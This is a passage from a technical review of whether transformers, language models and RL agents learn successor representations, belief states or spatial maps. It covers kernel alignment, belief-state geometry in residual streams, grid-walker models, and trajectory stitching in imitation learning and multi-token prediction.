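Bandits have no layout to learn, so this result isn't direct evidence about maps. It does show that we can't reliably infer an agent's algorithm from its near-optimal choices, which is a good reason to examine the maze network's internals. *Vintix II* (2026) applies the method beyond small rooms, using a single model across several domains, although that model has more parameters than training tokens.

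### One reward and a shortcut

Fang and Rajan's agent earned a near-maximal return in a new maze after finding the reward once. This result rules out the slow spread of values seen in the chain from A to B to C. It rules out little else, because a planner or an agent with a stored M could adjust just as quickly.

The shortcut tests are more informative. The agent took the shortcut in over 60% of them, compared with the 2% expected by chance. M would be adequate for shortcuts that join pieces of road the agent has already travelled, but others need a step it has never taken. An M learned from the record alone can't guide the agent to take such a step, because the estimated probability of an unseen transition is zero. A network trained on thousands of grids can fill in the missing link because its weights can store what the grids have in common, for example, that the cell east of one square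 is also the cell north of another.

### The same map for different mazes

The network's vectors for different states came to reflect the geometry of the maze as the record grew longer. In grids, most of this structure remained when Fang and Rajan removed the reward. Like M, such a map describes the maze more than the current goal. Fang and Rajan write that the result resembles predictive representation learning, although they imposed no predictive objective.

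Part of the geometry was already in the inputs, because the vectors for nearby states were more alike than those for distant ones. Fang and Rajan also trained on trees with uncorrelated inputs, which removes this similarity. Even when the inputs are correlated, that correlation alone doesn't explain why the structure grows with context, because the inputs for a given state don't change as the record gets longer.

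Neighbour mixing, which may produce the grid in Llama, is an obvious candidate explanation here too, because each entry in the record puts a state next to the one that followed it.

Fang and Rajan also found that states in the same position had similar vectors in different mazes, even though the mazes had different inputs. Blending raw input vectors wouldn't produce this similarity. The blend for the top left corner would be made of one set of vectors in the first maze and an unrelated set in the second, so the two blends wouldn't match. Ransome found this mismatch in Llama when the words changed places on the grid. Fang and Rajan's network appears instead to translate each new maze into a common set of coordinates.

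The successor representation, M, is compatible with this alignment but doesn't explain it. If the network listed expected visits in a fixed order of positions, the lists would also match from one grid to the next. But to build such a list, the network would first have to determine which input belongs in which position, and in an open grid that information is already enough to find the goal.

### What a fit to distance can show

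The comparison with predictive representations rests on a measure called kernel alignment. Researchers start with one vector per state and compute the dot product of every pair, which gives a table K of how similar the network makes each pair of states. They then draw up a second table, L, of how similar the states ought to be under some hypothesis. In the usual, centred form of the measure, they adjust both tables so that every row and column sums to zero, and compute

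alignment = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and it doesn't change if every vector is made longer by the same factor.

Fang and Rajan's second table was a distance kernel, in which two states at distance d have a similarity of γᵈ. They chose the γ that fit best, which was 0.8 for grids and 0.6 for trees. Unlike M, this kernel doesn't depend on how the agent explored. They didn't compute M for the policy that had explored the maze, so they didn't test whether the network had learned a successor representation.

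Alignment scores also have to be interpreted carefully, because a wrong map can score fairly high. Suppose there are three rooms in a row and γ = 0.8. If the network represents the rooms, in order, as 0, 1 and 2, the centred alignment with the distance kernel is 0.93. If it represents them as 0, 2 and 1, which is the wrong order, the alignment is still 0.51.

Another problem is that the uncorrected measure can be inflated when there are many more features than samples, even for random representations (*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, 2026). A 5 by 5 grid has only 25 states, while the network's vectors have 512 numbers each. If those numbers were random and unrelated to the grid, the centred alignment with the distance kernel at γ = 0.8 would still be about 0.52. Corrections exist, but Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*,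 show that no estimator of centred kernel alignment can be unbiased. They recommend a related distance that has an unbiased estimator.

But random vectors can't explain the best-fitting γ. Their alignment with the kernel rises as γ falls and is nearly 1 at γ = 0, where the kernel treats each state as similar only to itself. A best fit at γ = 0.8 suggests that the network represents nearby states as similar.

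Plain coordinates are a more serious alternative to a predictive map. If each state's vector contained only its row and column numbers, the vectors' alignment with the distance kernel at γ = 0.8 on the 5 by 5 grid would be 0.88. That would look like an excellent match, even though the vectors contain no predictions. A high score on this measure therefore can't distinguish a network that has learned where states are from one that has learned how often an explorer will visit them.

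The two kinds of knowledge are closely related in any case, as Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*. They consider a random walker that takes very small steps, and ask how likely it is to be at y after a short time τ if it started at x. Let G be the logarithm of that likelihood, measured relative to a uniform spread over the whole space. As τ shrinks,

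−4ατG → d(x, y)²

where α sets how fast the walker spreads and d is the length of the shortest path around any walls. Short-range predictions about a random walk therefore contain the map of distances. Over longer times, the same predictions reveal how well regions are connected. If a narrow doorway joins two rooms, a walker forgets which corner it started from long before it forgets which room it started in.

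Changing a doorway can also affect distances and predictions differently. Widening it may leave the shortest path between two points unchanged, so the distance kernel stays the same, but a wandering agent will cross more often. An open grid has no doorways, so it is unlikely to reveal this difference. Kong and colleagues explicitly trained their own model to tell which observations followed one another at each time scale. Their result concerns what such predictions contain, and it doesn't imply that a network with a good map of distances must have made those predictions.

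Training on optimal actions is another reason to expect a network to learn distances. If a reward of 1 lies d steps away and the episode ends there, the current state has value γᵈ for an agent that takes the shortest route. The distance kernel is thus a table of optimal values for every possible goal. Across thousands of mazes and goals, the best-action labels indicate which neighbour is closer to the goal, and they don't depend on how the explorer moved. A distance kernel is therefore a more natural product of such training than the explorer's M.

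### Neither stored values nor step-by-step search

If the network had learned a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in context, its internal activity should show evidence of it. If the network learned values, a suitable decoder should be able to recover its value estimates from that activity. If it planned, its memories of the places between the agent and the reward should matter when it chooses an action.

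Fang and Rajan looked for signs of standard value learning and standard planning. They tried to decode values from the network's activity. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to an output, to see which memories influenced a decision. They also masked attention to stop the network from reading selected memories, and checked its choices. The results fitted neither strategy.

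Transformers can run such algorithms. Liang and Lai trained networks that could carry out value learning in context, as did Wang and colleagues. Lin and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate UCB-VI, a planning algorithm that estimates transition probabilities, computes values from them and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. But Fang and Rajan's network had a different target and only three layers. If it applied the transition matrix P once per layer, it would cover three steps, while opposite corners of the grid are eight moves apart. Even a method that doubled its reach in every layer would not cover the longest routes in the trees.

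The training target particularly affects whether a network needs to represent values. In an open grid, the best action depends on the direction of the reward, while the value depends on its distance. The best move is the same whether the reward is one step east or four steps east, but with γ = 0.9 the current state is worth 90% of the reward in the first case and 66% in the second. A network that has to output only the move doesn't need to represent that difference.

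These negative results have limits. A decoder may miss a value that the network stores in an unusual form. Masking the route at decision time gives good evidence against a search at that point, but it would not detect a search that the network had already completed while processing the record. The algorithms that Fang and Rajan recovered do some of their computation in advance.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a recurrent network that learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, by model-free reinforcement learning. The network learned parts of a model of the game without being given one. When it extends a planned path, it activates the squares that a move in a given direction would reach, and it assigns negative activation to moves into walls. Where two path segments conflict, it tends to keep the one with the stronger activation.

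So a network can learn to plan without a planning objective. The Sokoban network had to find good moves on its own, while Fang and Rajan's was given the answers as labels. The puzzles also differ, because a push in Sokoban can make the puzzle permanently unsolvable, and heading towards the goal is no substitute for looking ahead. The two studies don't show which of these differences explains the different results.

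### An angle to the goal

Fang and Rajan conclude that in grids the network uses its map to work out the angle from the agent to the reward. Suppose the reward is three cells east and one cell north of the agent, about 18° from due east. The nearest compass direction is east, and a step east is on a shortest path. In an open grid, stepping in the nearest compass direction always works, because that is the direction in which the agent has furthest to go.

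The method makes one comparison between two positions in a shared coordinate system. This doesn't get harder as the reward gets further away, so it suits a shallow network. The method also explains shortcuts, since the angle between positions doesn't depend on which steps the agent has tried before. It would fail when a wall is in the way, because the angle gives only the straight-line direction, and a successor representation would do better there.

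Whether a network forms coordinates depends on its training task. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, each on a million 4 by 4 grids. The cells had arbitrary two-letter names that were new for each grid, and compass words between the names gave the direction of each move.

One model learned to continue random walks. By the eighth of its 12 layers, a linear probe could recover a cell's coordinates with an R² of about 0.93 (1 would be perfect). The researchers then erased the vectors for earlier compass words at different depths and had the model complete loops of four to 12 moves. Its accuracy was close to zero when they erased the vectors in the early layers, and 100% when they erased them in the eighth layer or later. The model had apparently turned the list of moves into a position by the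 eighth layer and no longer needed the list.

Other models learned to produce shortest paths between two cells. They did well on the kind of problem they had trained on, but they still depended on the compass words in every layer. The first learned from walks that visited each cell exactly once. It scored 100% on shortest paths with such walks in the prompt, and 3.6% on paths from one edge of a 5 by 5 grid to the other. Further training with random walks in the prompt helped it generalise, but it still depended on the compass words.

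Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which exploration encourages maps and goals encourage shortcuts. Fang and Rajan's network doesn't fit that view easily, because its targets were goal-directed and it still developed a map. But the comparison isn't clean, because Fang and Rajan gave their network random exploration as input and had it output one action at a time instead of a whole path. The second shortest-path model also started from the weights of the first, so it may have kept what the first had learned. A network trained from scratch on shortest paths with random walks in the prompt would be a better test.

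The map in the random-walk model isn't obviously a successor representation either. In the model's last layers, the four central cells of the grid formed a single cluster. All four allow moves in every direction, so they are equivalent for predicting the next compass word, but their rows of M differ because each cell is closer to a different corner. The coordinates in the middle layers had given way to a summary of the available moves, which is the information required for the next prediction.

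### Tags on the way to the reward

An angle is useless in a tree, where two branches may run side by side and join only at the root. Fang and Rajan find that in trees the network tags the transitions on the critical path to the reward. Each remembered transition has its own token in the input, and the network adds the tag to that token's vector as it processes the record, then reads the tag when it chooses an action. They describe this as caching intermediate computations in memory tokens, which then hold the results of some reasoning as well as the raw experience.

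A tree with seven states shows why tags are enough. The root has two children, L and R. L has children LL and LR, and R has children RL and RR. The reward is at LR. The agent needs only two tagged transitions, from the root to L and from L to LR, and one rule: take a tagged transition if there is one, and otherwise go back towards the root. An agent starting at RR finds no tag there or at R, so it moves up to the root, then follows the tags to L and LR. This is the shortest route, and the agent never has to look more than one step ahead. In a full tree of 127 states with the reward at a dead end, six tags would be enough.

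To place the tags, the network has to find the states between the root and the reward. In a deep tree, three layers are too few to trace the path one link per layer. Where the inputs are correlated with distance, the network may recognise a state on the path partly by its similarity to the rewarded state. Whatever the mechanism, the network does this small piece of planning once and can then reuse the result for any query state.

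This has much in common with a successor representation. Both replace a search at decision time with something the agent can look up, and in both, an entry beside one state can depend on events many steps away. For example, the tag on the step from the root to L exists only because LR, two moves from the root, has a reward. The two would nearly coincide if a walker only ever moved away from the root. The column of M for the rewarded state would then be non-zero at that state and at every state on the path down to it, and zero everywhere else. The tags would show where that column is non-zero, but not how large its entries are.

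A tag records that a transition leads the right way, but it doesn't record an amount. The tags contain no discount factor, so they can't be used to weigh a small reward nearby against a large one far off. They also contain no information about the policy that produced the record. If an explorer turns back at random, the reward's column of M has no zeros, because the explorer may eventually reach the reward from anywhere in the tree.

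Most importantly, the tags depend on where the reward is. If it moves from LR to RL, both tags become useless, and the network has to mark the transitions from the root to R and from R to RL instead. The same move would leave M unchanged. The tags encode the route to one particular goal, which is all the network needed to predict the training labels.

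## The case that next-token predictors store the state that determines the future, not a sum over it

Fang and Rajan's network kept only as much information about distant rewards as its training labels required. Similarly, a network trained to predict the next token needs whatever information the past contains about the future, but its training doesn't require it to add up future visits to each state. It could therefore store everything needed to compute the successor representation, M, without computing it.

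Statisticians call a summary of the past a sufficient statistic if the rest of the past would not improve any prediction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives a definition for token sequences, in which the summary is called a belief state. A summary b of the tokens so far is a belief state if, for every bounded function f of the tokens still to come,

E[ f(future) | b ] = E[ f(future) | all tokens so far ]

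In a random walk over words, the discounted number of future visits to a word is one such function, since it can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). A belief state therefore determines the expected visits for every γ, as well as the probability of the next token and of every longer sequence. If the graph is known, the current word is itself a belief state, because earlier words add no information about the future. When the source has states that the observer can't see, the belief state may also depend on earlier tokens.

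### A process with three hidden states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The process has three hidden states. S₀ emits a 0 and moves to S₁, S₁ emits a 1 and moves to Sᵣ, and Sᵣ emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability and moves back to S₀. This is a hidden Markov process, in which the next token and the next hidden state depend only on the current hidden state.

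An observer who knows the cycle but not the current position starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. S₁ always emits a 1 and Sᵣ does so half the time, so the source was twice as likely to be in S₁ as in Sᵣ. It has since moved one step, so it is now in Sᵣ with probability 2/3 and in S₀ with probability 1/3. If the next token is a 0, the same reasoning leaves S₀ and S₁ equally likely. In general, if b is the current belief and T holds the probabilities of emitting the observed token while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is bT divided by the sum of its entries.

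The hidden states follow a fixed cycle of three, so the source reaches a state d steps ahead after d steps and then again every three steps. The corresponding entry of M is therefore γᵈ/(1 − γ³). With γ = 0.9, the entries for d = 0, 1 and 2 are 3.69, 3.32 and 2.99. If an observer is unsure of the current state, the expected discounted visits are bM, the average of the rows of M weighted by the observer's belief b.

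| Tokens so far | Belief in S₀, S₁, Sᵣ | Chance that the next token is 0 | Expected visits to S₀, S₁, Sᵣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3.34, 3.51, 3.15 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 3.32, 2.99, 3.69 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3.69, 3.32, 2.99 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the next two tokens are never both 0 in the first case and are both 0 half the time in the second. A network that kept only the next-token probabilities would lose this difference. The belief contains everything needed to predict the process, so a network that kept it would never have to multiply by M. Changing γ to 0.5 would change every number in the last column but would not affect the beliefs.

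A state can also consist entirely of predictions. In reinforcement learning, a predictive state representation is a list of probabilities for chosen tests, where a test is a possible sequence of future observations, together with the agent's actions if it has any. The list must be a sufficient statistic. For this process, two tests are enough. If p is the probability that the next token is 0, and q is the probability that the next two are both 0, then the belief in Sᵣ is 2q, the belief in S₀ is p − q, and the belief in S₁ is 1 − p − q. After "1, 0", p is 1/2 and q is 0. After "0, 1", both are 1/2. These two numbers determine the probability of every future sequence, though neither is a discounted sum.

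The belief and the expected visits are nevertheless hard to tell apart inside a network. M is invertible, so multiplying the visits by M⁻¹ gives back the belief, and a stored row of M would itself qualify as a belief state. A linear probe that can read b can also read bM equally well, at any γ, because it can include the multiplication by M in its own weights. A probe's good fit to either M or the belief is therefore poor evidence about whether the network has computed M. Better evidence would have to come from how the network produces and arranges its activations.

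### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The beliefs an observer can reach about the hidden state form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct beliefs reproduced this fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and held up on the 80% of the data that the regression had not used. Shuffling which belief belonged to which input collapsed it to a point.

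In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief, so the fractal could just reflect the network's next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. The regression failed on each layer separately but succeeded on the concatenated activations of all the layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network therefore kept distinctions between belief states that don't affect the next token.

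Shai and colleagues' explanation is that two pasts with the same next-token probabilities may require different predictions later, and a network that merged them could not separate them again. For recurrent networks this follows from an older theorem, because such a network carries everything forward in a single vector. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it could rebuild the distinction when needed. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious in this case. They also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't strictly require the linear geometry, though training tends to produce it.

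Two studies from 2025 built on this work, according to *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026). Piotrowski and colleagues proposed and tested a way for attention to update beliefs, and Riechers and colleagues extended the analysis to recurrent networks and a wider class of processes.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token at each step. A belief over all 243 combinations of states varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only ten. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations. The theory had predicted that this would take ten dimensions for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint one. Even when noise made separate beliefs less accurate, the transformers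 first used about ten dimensions and only later used more. Recurrent networks showed the same pattern less clearly.

This is good evidence about how networks divide up a state, but weaker evidence about M. In these five processes, each belief corresponds exactly to one next-token distribution, so the experiments can't show that the network stored more than that distribution. Five separate tables of expected visits would also fit in ten dimensions.

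### Hidden processes in a prompt

Those networks were trained on the processes they represented. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models form belief states for a process that appears only in the prompt. They gave six open-weight models, including the Llama-3.1-8B model from the copying debate, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they had designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

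Some of this fit comes from a record of recent letters. In one control, the letters were independent of each other, so there was no hidden process to infer. For three of four representative processes, a probe could still recover surprisingly well the beliefs that the latest letters would have implied under the real process. The probe did better on prompts from the real process in most cases, but not all. After enough context, the predictions of the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of an ideal predictor that could see only the last three to five letters. A copying circuit that matched short strings of letters might do as well. But readouts trained on the models' internal activations usually predicted better than the models' own outputs, so the models contained more information than they used.

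The researchers also shifted the activations at the last ten positions towards a different belief. Predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, while shifts to random beliefs had no such effect. But a belief includes the next-token probabilities, and these alone could explain the change. Balcells and colleagues altered the rest of the belief and could read the change in later layers. It remains unresolved whether this change affected predictions beyond the next token, which is the information a table of future visits would add.

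*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses more realistic training data, natural-looking text with a hidden variable that takes one of eight values. A linear regression could read the correct beliefs about this variable from the trained model's residual stream, although they were noisier than an ideal observer's. R² was about 0.08 higher than in a control, which the researchers attribute to the model having learned how one hidden state constrains the next.

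### Walks that must end at a fixed point

The grid-walker study shows most clearly how a network produces such a state. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid and takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down. The researchers choose its path at random from all the paths that end at a required point. A move is therefore more likely if it leaves more ways to reach that point in the remaining steps, and the researchers can calculate these probabilities exactly.

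Suppose the walker has to end where it started. After eight steps it is two squares to the right, with 12 steps left. It then has a 34% chance of moving left, compared with 17% for right and 24% each for up and down. If it had reached the same square after only two steps, the chance of moving left would be 31%, because it would have 18 steps left to get back. Position and time together are a sufficient statistic for predicting the next move, so the order of the earlier moves doesn't matter.

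The researchers used three variants of the task. In one, the walk has to return to the origin. In another, it ends at one of two points, four squares to the left or right of the origin. In the third, it has to return to the origin on a grid with obstacles at four squares. They trained 36 transformers with one or two layers, which saw up to eight moves and learned only to predict the next one. The loss reached its lowest possible value on all three variants.

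Just after the first attention step, the residual stream contained the walker's average horizontal move, its average vertical move and approximately the logarithm of the time. The researchers also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from these three numbers, and got an R² between 0.86 and 0.99 in the models they examined most closely. This reverse fit shows that the activations contain little besides the three numbers, which reading the numbers from the activations could not show.

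They could also explain how the network does it:

1. The attention head gives roughly equal weight to every move so far.
2. Each move contributes a direction vector, and opposite moves have opposite vectors.
3. Each position in the sequence also contributes a vector of its own, and the average of these indicates how much time has passed.

After right, right, up and right, for example, the walker is at (3, 1), and its average move is (0.75, 0.25). Multiplying that average by the number of time steps, four, gives its position. This calculation uses only past moves, with no discounting or future visits.

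Comparing the variants gives more direct evidence against M. Kernel alignment between well-trained networks from different variants was 0.95 to 0.97 at this stage, and never below 0.72. Expected future visits differ considerably between variants, since some walks return to the centre and others end four squares away. Networks that stored those visits should therefore have different maps for different variants, but their maps were nearly the same. High alignment can hide differences between smooth maps, and the study doesn't compute M for comparison, though the account of the attention head makes this less of a concern.

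The layers after attention turned the shared map into next-step probabilities for each variant. Alignment between the return-to-origin networks and the single-layer obstacle networks fell from 0.82 before these layers to 0.43 after them. The network first holds enough information to predict the whole future and then reduces it to a prediction of the next step, which is the reverse of what one would expect if later layers represented steps further ahead.

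The obstacles also allowed a test like the one with the three-bit process. They block the squares to the left and right of (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), so a walker at any of these positions goes up or down with equal probability, but the longer futures differ. The map after attention still separated the three positions. This rules out a network that stores only next-step probabilities, but a table of future visits would also separate them.

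It is also doubtful that the network keeps these three positions apart because it will need the difference later. A transformer averages the moves again at every step, so it would lose nothing by merging the positions now. The researchers suggest that the extra detail survives because attention can compute position so easily.

Recurrent networks can't do this because they must carry the position forward. The researchers trained 60 of them, and all but a few of the smallest on the obstacle task reached essentially the same loss. Probes could read position and time from the networks' activations, but predicting the activations from position and time gave a fit of only 0.48 to 0.79. The networks had no separate stage for position and mixed it with other information. How a network stores the information its task requires therefore depends on its design.

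### Maps from predicting the next observation

Learning to predict one step ahead can also produce a map when the individual observations contain no spatial information. In *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021) assigned five random playing cards to each square of a 5 by 5 grid. A small network learned to predict the cards at the next square from the cards at the current square and a move. The grid appeared in the leading principal components of the network's hidden layer, even though the network could have memorised 125 separate answers, one for each combination of square and move.

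Recanatesi and colleagues explain this with a short derivation. Suppose square s′ lies just north of s. Moving north from s and staying put at s′ lead to the same cards, and the network learned to give both cases the same internal vector. If that vector is roughly a sum of one part for the square and one for the move, then

w(s′) − w(s) = w(north) − w(stay)

The right-hand side is the same for every square, so each step north shifts the representation by the same amount. The same holds for the other directions, so the representations form a grid, and the argument requires only one-step predictions.

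Without the moves as input, the network learned a distorted grid because it gave similar vectors to squares with overlapping sets of possible next observations. This overlap also depends on only one step, but a plot of the grid can't distinguish it from M, as with neighbour mixing in Llama.

In a larger experiment, a recurrent network predicted what an agent would see next as it wandered around a square arena with coloured walls. Its neurons became tuned to particular places. This tuning didn't appear when the researchers trained the same network to reproduce what the agent currently saw, so prediction mattered. But they didn't test whether the tuning reflects one step of prediction or many, and they didn't compare it with M.

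M also depends on the agent's policy, so one might look for maps that change with behaviour. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found such changes in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, where agents learned to predict the next position and the chance of a reward in a tree-shaped maze with 127 positions. The maps were orderly and followed the tree's branches in agents that mostly explored, but were disorganised in agents that mostly pursued the reward. Models trained on the paths of real mice differed in a similar way.

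This fits a successor representation, but a simpler explanation is that the reward-seeking agents visited less of the maze and predicted its transitions less accurately. A poor one-step model would produce a poor map whether or not the network summed future visits. Shilova and colleagues mention successor representations as related work but do not compare each agent's map with the successor matrix M of its own policy. That comparison would be a more informative test.

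A model can predict accurately without learning an orderly map. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) recorded thousands of neurons while mice learned two virtual tracks that had long stretches in common but different reward locations. With learning, hippocampal activity became almost unrelated at places that looked alike but led to different events. Standard recurrent networks and transformers learned to predict the next input accurately, yet their activity at such places stayed highly correlated. Sun and colleagues point out that good predictions only require the states to differ in the few dimensions that the output uses. Recurrent networks with a softmax activation function did develop separate patterns.

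### The random walk in Llama

These results suggest another reading of the graph experiment by Demircan and colleagues. Once Llama has inferred the graph, the current node is a complete belief state for the walk. If the residual stream represents the 15 nodes with linearly independent vectors, there is a linear map from those vectors to the rows of M, whether or not Llama has computed M. The same is true of P, or any other table with one row per node.

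To compute M, a network would need a process that sums over future states, such as the feedback loop Tsurumi and Morita used. Even that loop gives exact rows of M only if the neurons respond linearly. No one has identified such a process in a next-token predictor, whereas the grid-walker study traced the averaging that produces its model's map.

However, the belief-state account doesn't explain why Demircan and colleagues found similar vectors for nodes in the same community, or latents that matched M better than they matched P. When the graph is known, the account requires only that the model distinguish the 15 nodes, which it could do with 15 unrelated vectors. The clusters in Llama must have another cause, which could be neighbour mixing or a partial sum over future visits.

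## The case that long-range predictive structure has to be trained for

Next-word and next-action losses don't require a model to sum over future states. Researchers who train agents to imitate recorded behaviour therefore conclude that an agent may learn every recorded route perfectly and still fail on a new route made from parts of two old ones, unless its training also includes a loss that covers distant states.

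### Two recordings that share a stop

Suppose one recording goes from A to B and stops, another starts at B and goes to C, and none goes from A to C. Getting from A to C requires joining the two recordings, which reinforcement learning researchers call stitching. TD learning does this automatically because it uses one transition at a time and ignores which recording the transition came from. Once B's row of M includes C, the update for the step from A to B adds C to A's row. A Monte Carlo method, which counts later visits within each recording, leaves M(A, C) at 0 however many copies of the two recordings it gets.

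Imitation learning has the same gap. In goal-conditioned cloning, the agent learns to reproduce the recorded action at a state, given a later state in the same recording as the goal. It can therefore practise going from A to B in one recording and from B to C in another without ever practising going from A to C. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) proves that when several policies produced the recordings, some pairs of state and goal may never occur together, even with unlimited data.

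Researchers tested two imitation learners in simulated mazes: the Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a history of states, actions and goals, and a simpler network called RvS. In an existing set of mazes, most of the test pairs were already in the training data, which may explain why imitation had looked so good there. They therefore collected new data in which each policy kept to its own region, and tested routes between regions, where both learners struggled. Ten times as much data barely helped the Decision Transformer, and extra layers had no effect.

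The researchers then changed only the goals in the training data. For some examples, they found another recording that passed close to the original goal and used a later state from it as the new goal. The step from A towards B could then also serve as an example of how to head for C. Both learners improved on five of six tasks, so their architectures could produce joined routes once the data contained them. This fits with the shortcuts Fang and Rajan's agent took, since its training labels came from optimal policies and already reflected the whole maze.

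More recent work has not removed the weakness in plain imitation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes stitching as the central limitation of the Decision Transformer. In a maze example in *QHyer* (2026), the Decision Transformer failed to reach the goal, while a value-learning method and a sequence model given value estimates both reached it.

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) challenges the view that stitching needs TD learning. It reports experiments in which agents learned to carry boxes around a grid. In one task, the agents trained on moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and were tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. A TD learner was nearly perfect on the test with one box but scored 0% with four, and two Monte Carlo learners did much worse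 on the test than in training even with one. In another task, some boxes were already in place during training but none were during the test. One Monte Carlo learner did well on the test with four boxes, although it had never had to move more than three in training. Larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of learner, and network size mattered more than the choice between them.

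This challenges the need for TD but not the need for a long-range training signal, because every learner in the study trained on discounted returns or on which states follow which over many steps. That signal could explain why increasing model size helped here while adding layers did not help the Decision Transformer. However, these agents also collected their own data, totaling 500 million transitions, which could explain the difference too.

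### Paths through a memorised graph

Language-model researchers have found a similar weakness in path-finding. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on paths through a directed graph. Each training sequence named a source and a target, then listed a path between them. At test time, the model had to write a path for a new source and target.

A valid next node must be a neighbour of the current node, and the target must be reachable from it. Wang and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can store both kinds of information. In their simplified model, the score of a candidate next node k, when the current node is i and the target is j, is

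score(k) = W₁(i, k) + W₂(j, k)

During training, W₁ comes to store the links between neighbours, and W₂ comes to store which nodes lead to which targets. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how often training paths moved to k compared with how probable the model made that move. If no training path to j moved to k, that frequency is zero, and training keeps lowering W₂(j, k). In the example with two recordings, the path to C starts at B but never moves to B. Training therefore lowers the weight for B when the target is C, although an agent at A needs that weight to be high.

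So next-token training can actively discourage stitching. But the penalty arises because the simplified model uses the same weight for every current node. Source A and target C never occur together in training, so a more flexible network could predict B for that pair without increasing its training loss. Yet models with up to six layers and six attention heads also had trouble stitching.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested whether predicting further ahead helps. They used random graphs of 100 nodes and always included every link in the training data. The table groups test pairs by the number of steps from the source to the nearest node that a training path moved to on its way to the same target. The route from A to C would be in the third row.

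| Steps | Next token only | Two tokens (Meta's design) | Three tokens (improved design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| 1 | 86.6% | 85.5% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 72.0% |
| 3 or more | 30.8% | 36.1% | 45.4% |

The improved design gives the true next node to the part of the network that predicts later tokens, and replaces a simple linear map there with a small transformer. It seems to help most on the hardest routes, where there was also the most room for improvement. It removed 21% to 23% of the errors in each of the last three rows, as one might expect if the model had just trained better. Meta's design is more informative because it did slightly worse than next-token training on the easy routes and better on the hard ones.

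The weights provide more direct evidence. The loss on the second token raises W₂ for any node that leads to another node already on the way to the target, including nodes that no path to that target had used. Like TD, this extends a known prediction back by one link. In a simplified model that already had the correct links, the average weight was 0.63 for node–target pairs seen in training, 0.34 for unseen pairs whose weights the second-token loss could raise, and −0.01 for the rest.

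Two-token training didn't always help. On graphs of 300 nodes, it was less accurate than next-token training (50.1% versus 56.2%) until the researchers made the model's vectors longer. Zhong and colleagues note that Meta and DeepSeek have adopted multi-token prediction for language models. Those models are therefore trained to predict beyond the next token, but only by a few tokens.

### Adding future states to the loss

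*Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a longer-range signal to a robot arm's imitation training. Its method, TRA, encodes the current camera image, the goal image and the written instruction as vectors in a shared space. One loss trains the robot to imitate, and another matches instructions with goal images. A third pulls the vector for a state towards that of a later state in the same recording and pushes it away from those of unrelated states. The later state is k steps ahead, where k is chosen at random and its probability is multiplied by γ for each extra step. Each state is therefore paired with later states in proportion to how often they are visited after it, with more distant visits counting less.

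The aim is for B and C to have similar vectors as goals, so that an agent at A given the goal C acts as if the goal were B. The researchers prove a bound on the error for longer tasks, but the proof assumes the policy already acts as if it were aiming for intermediate states.

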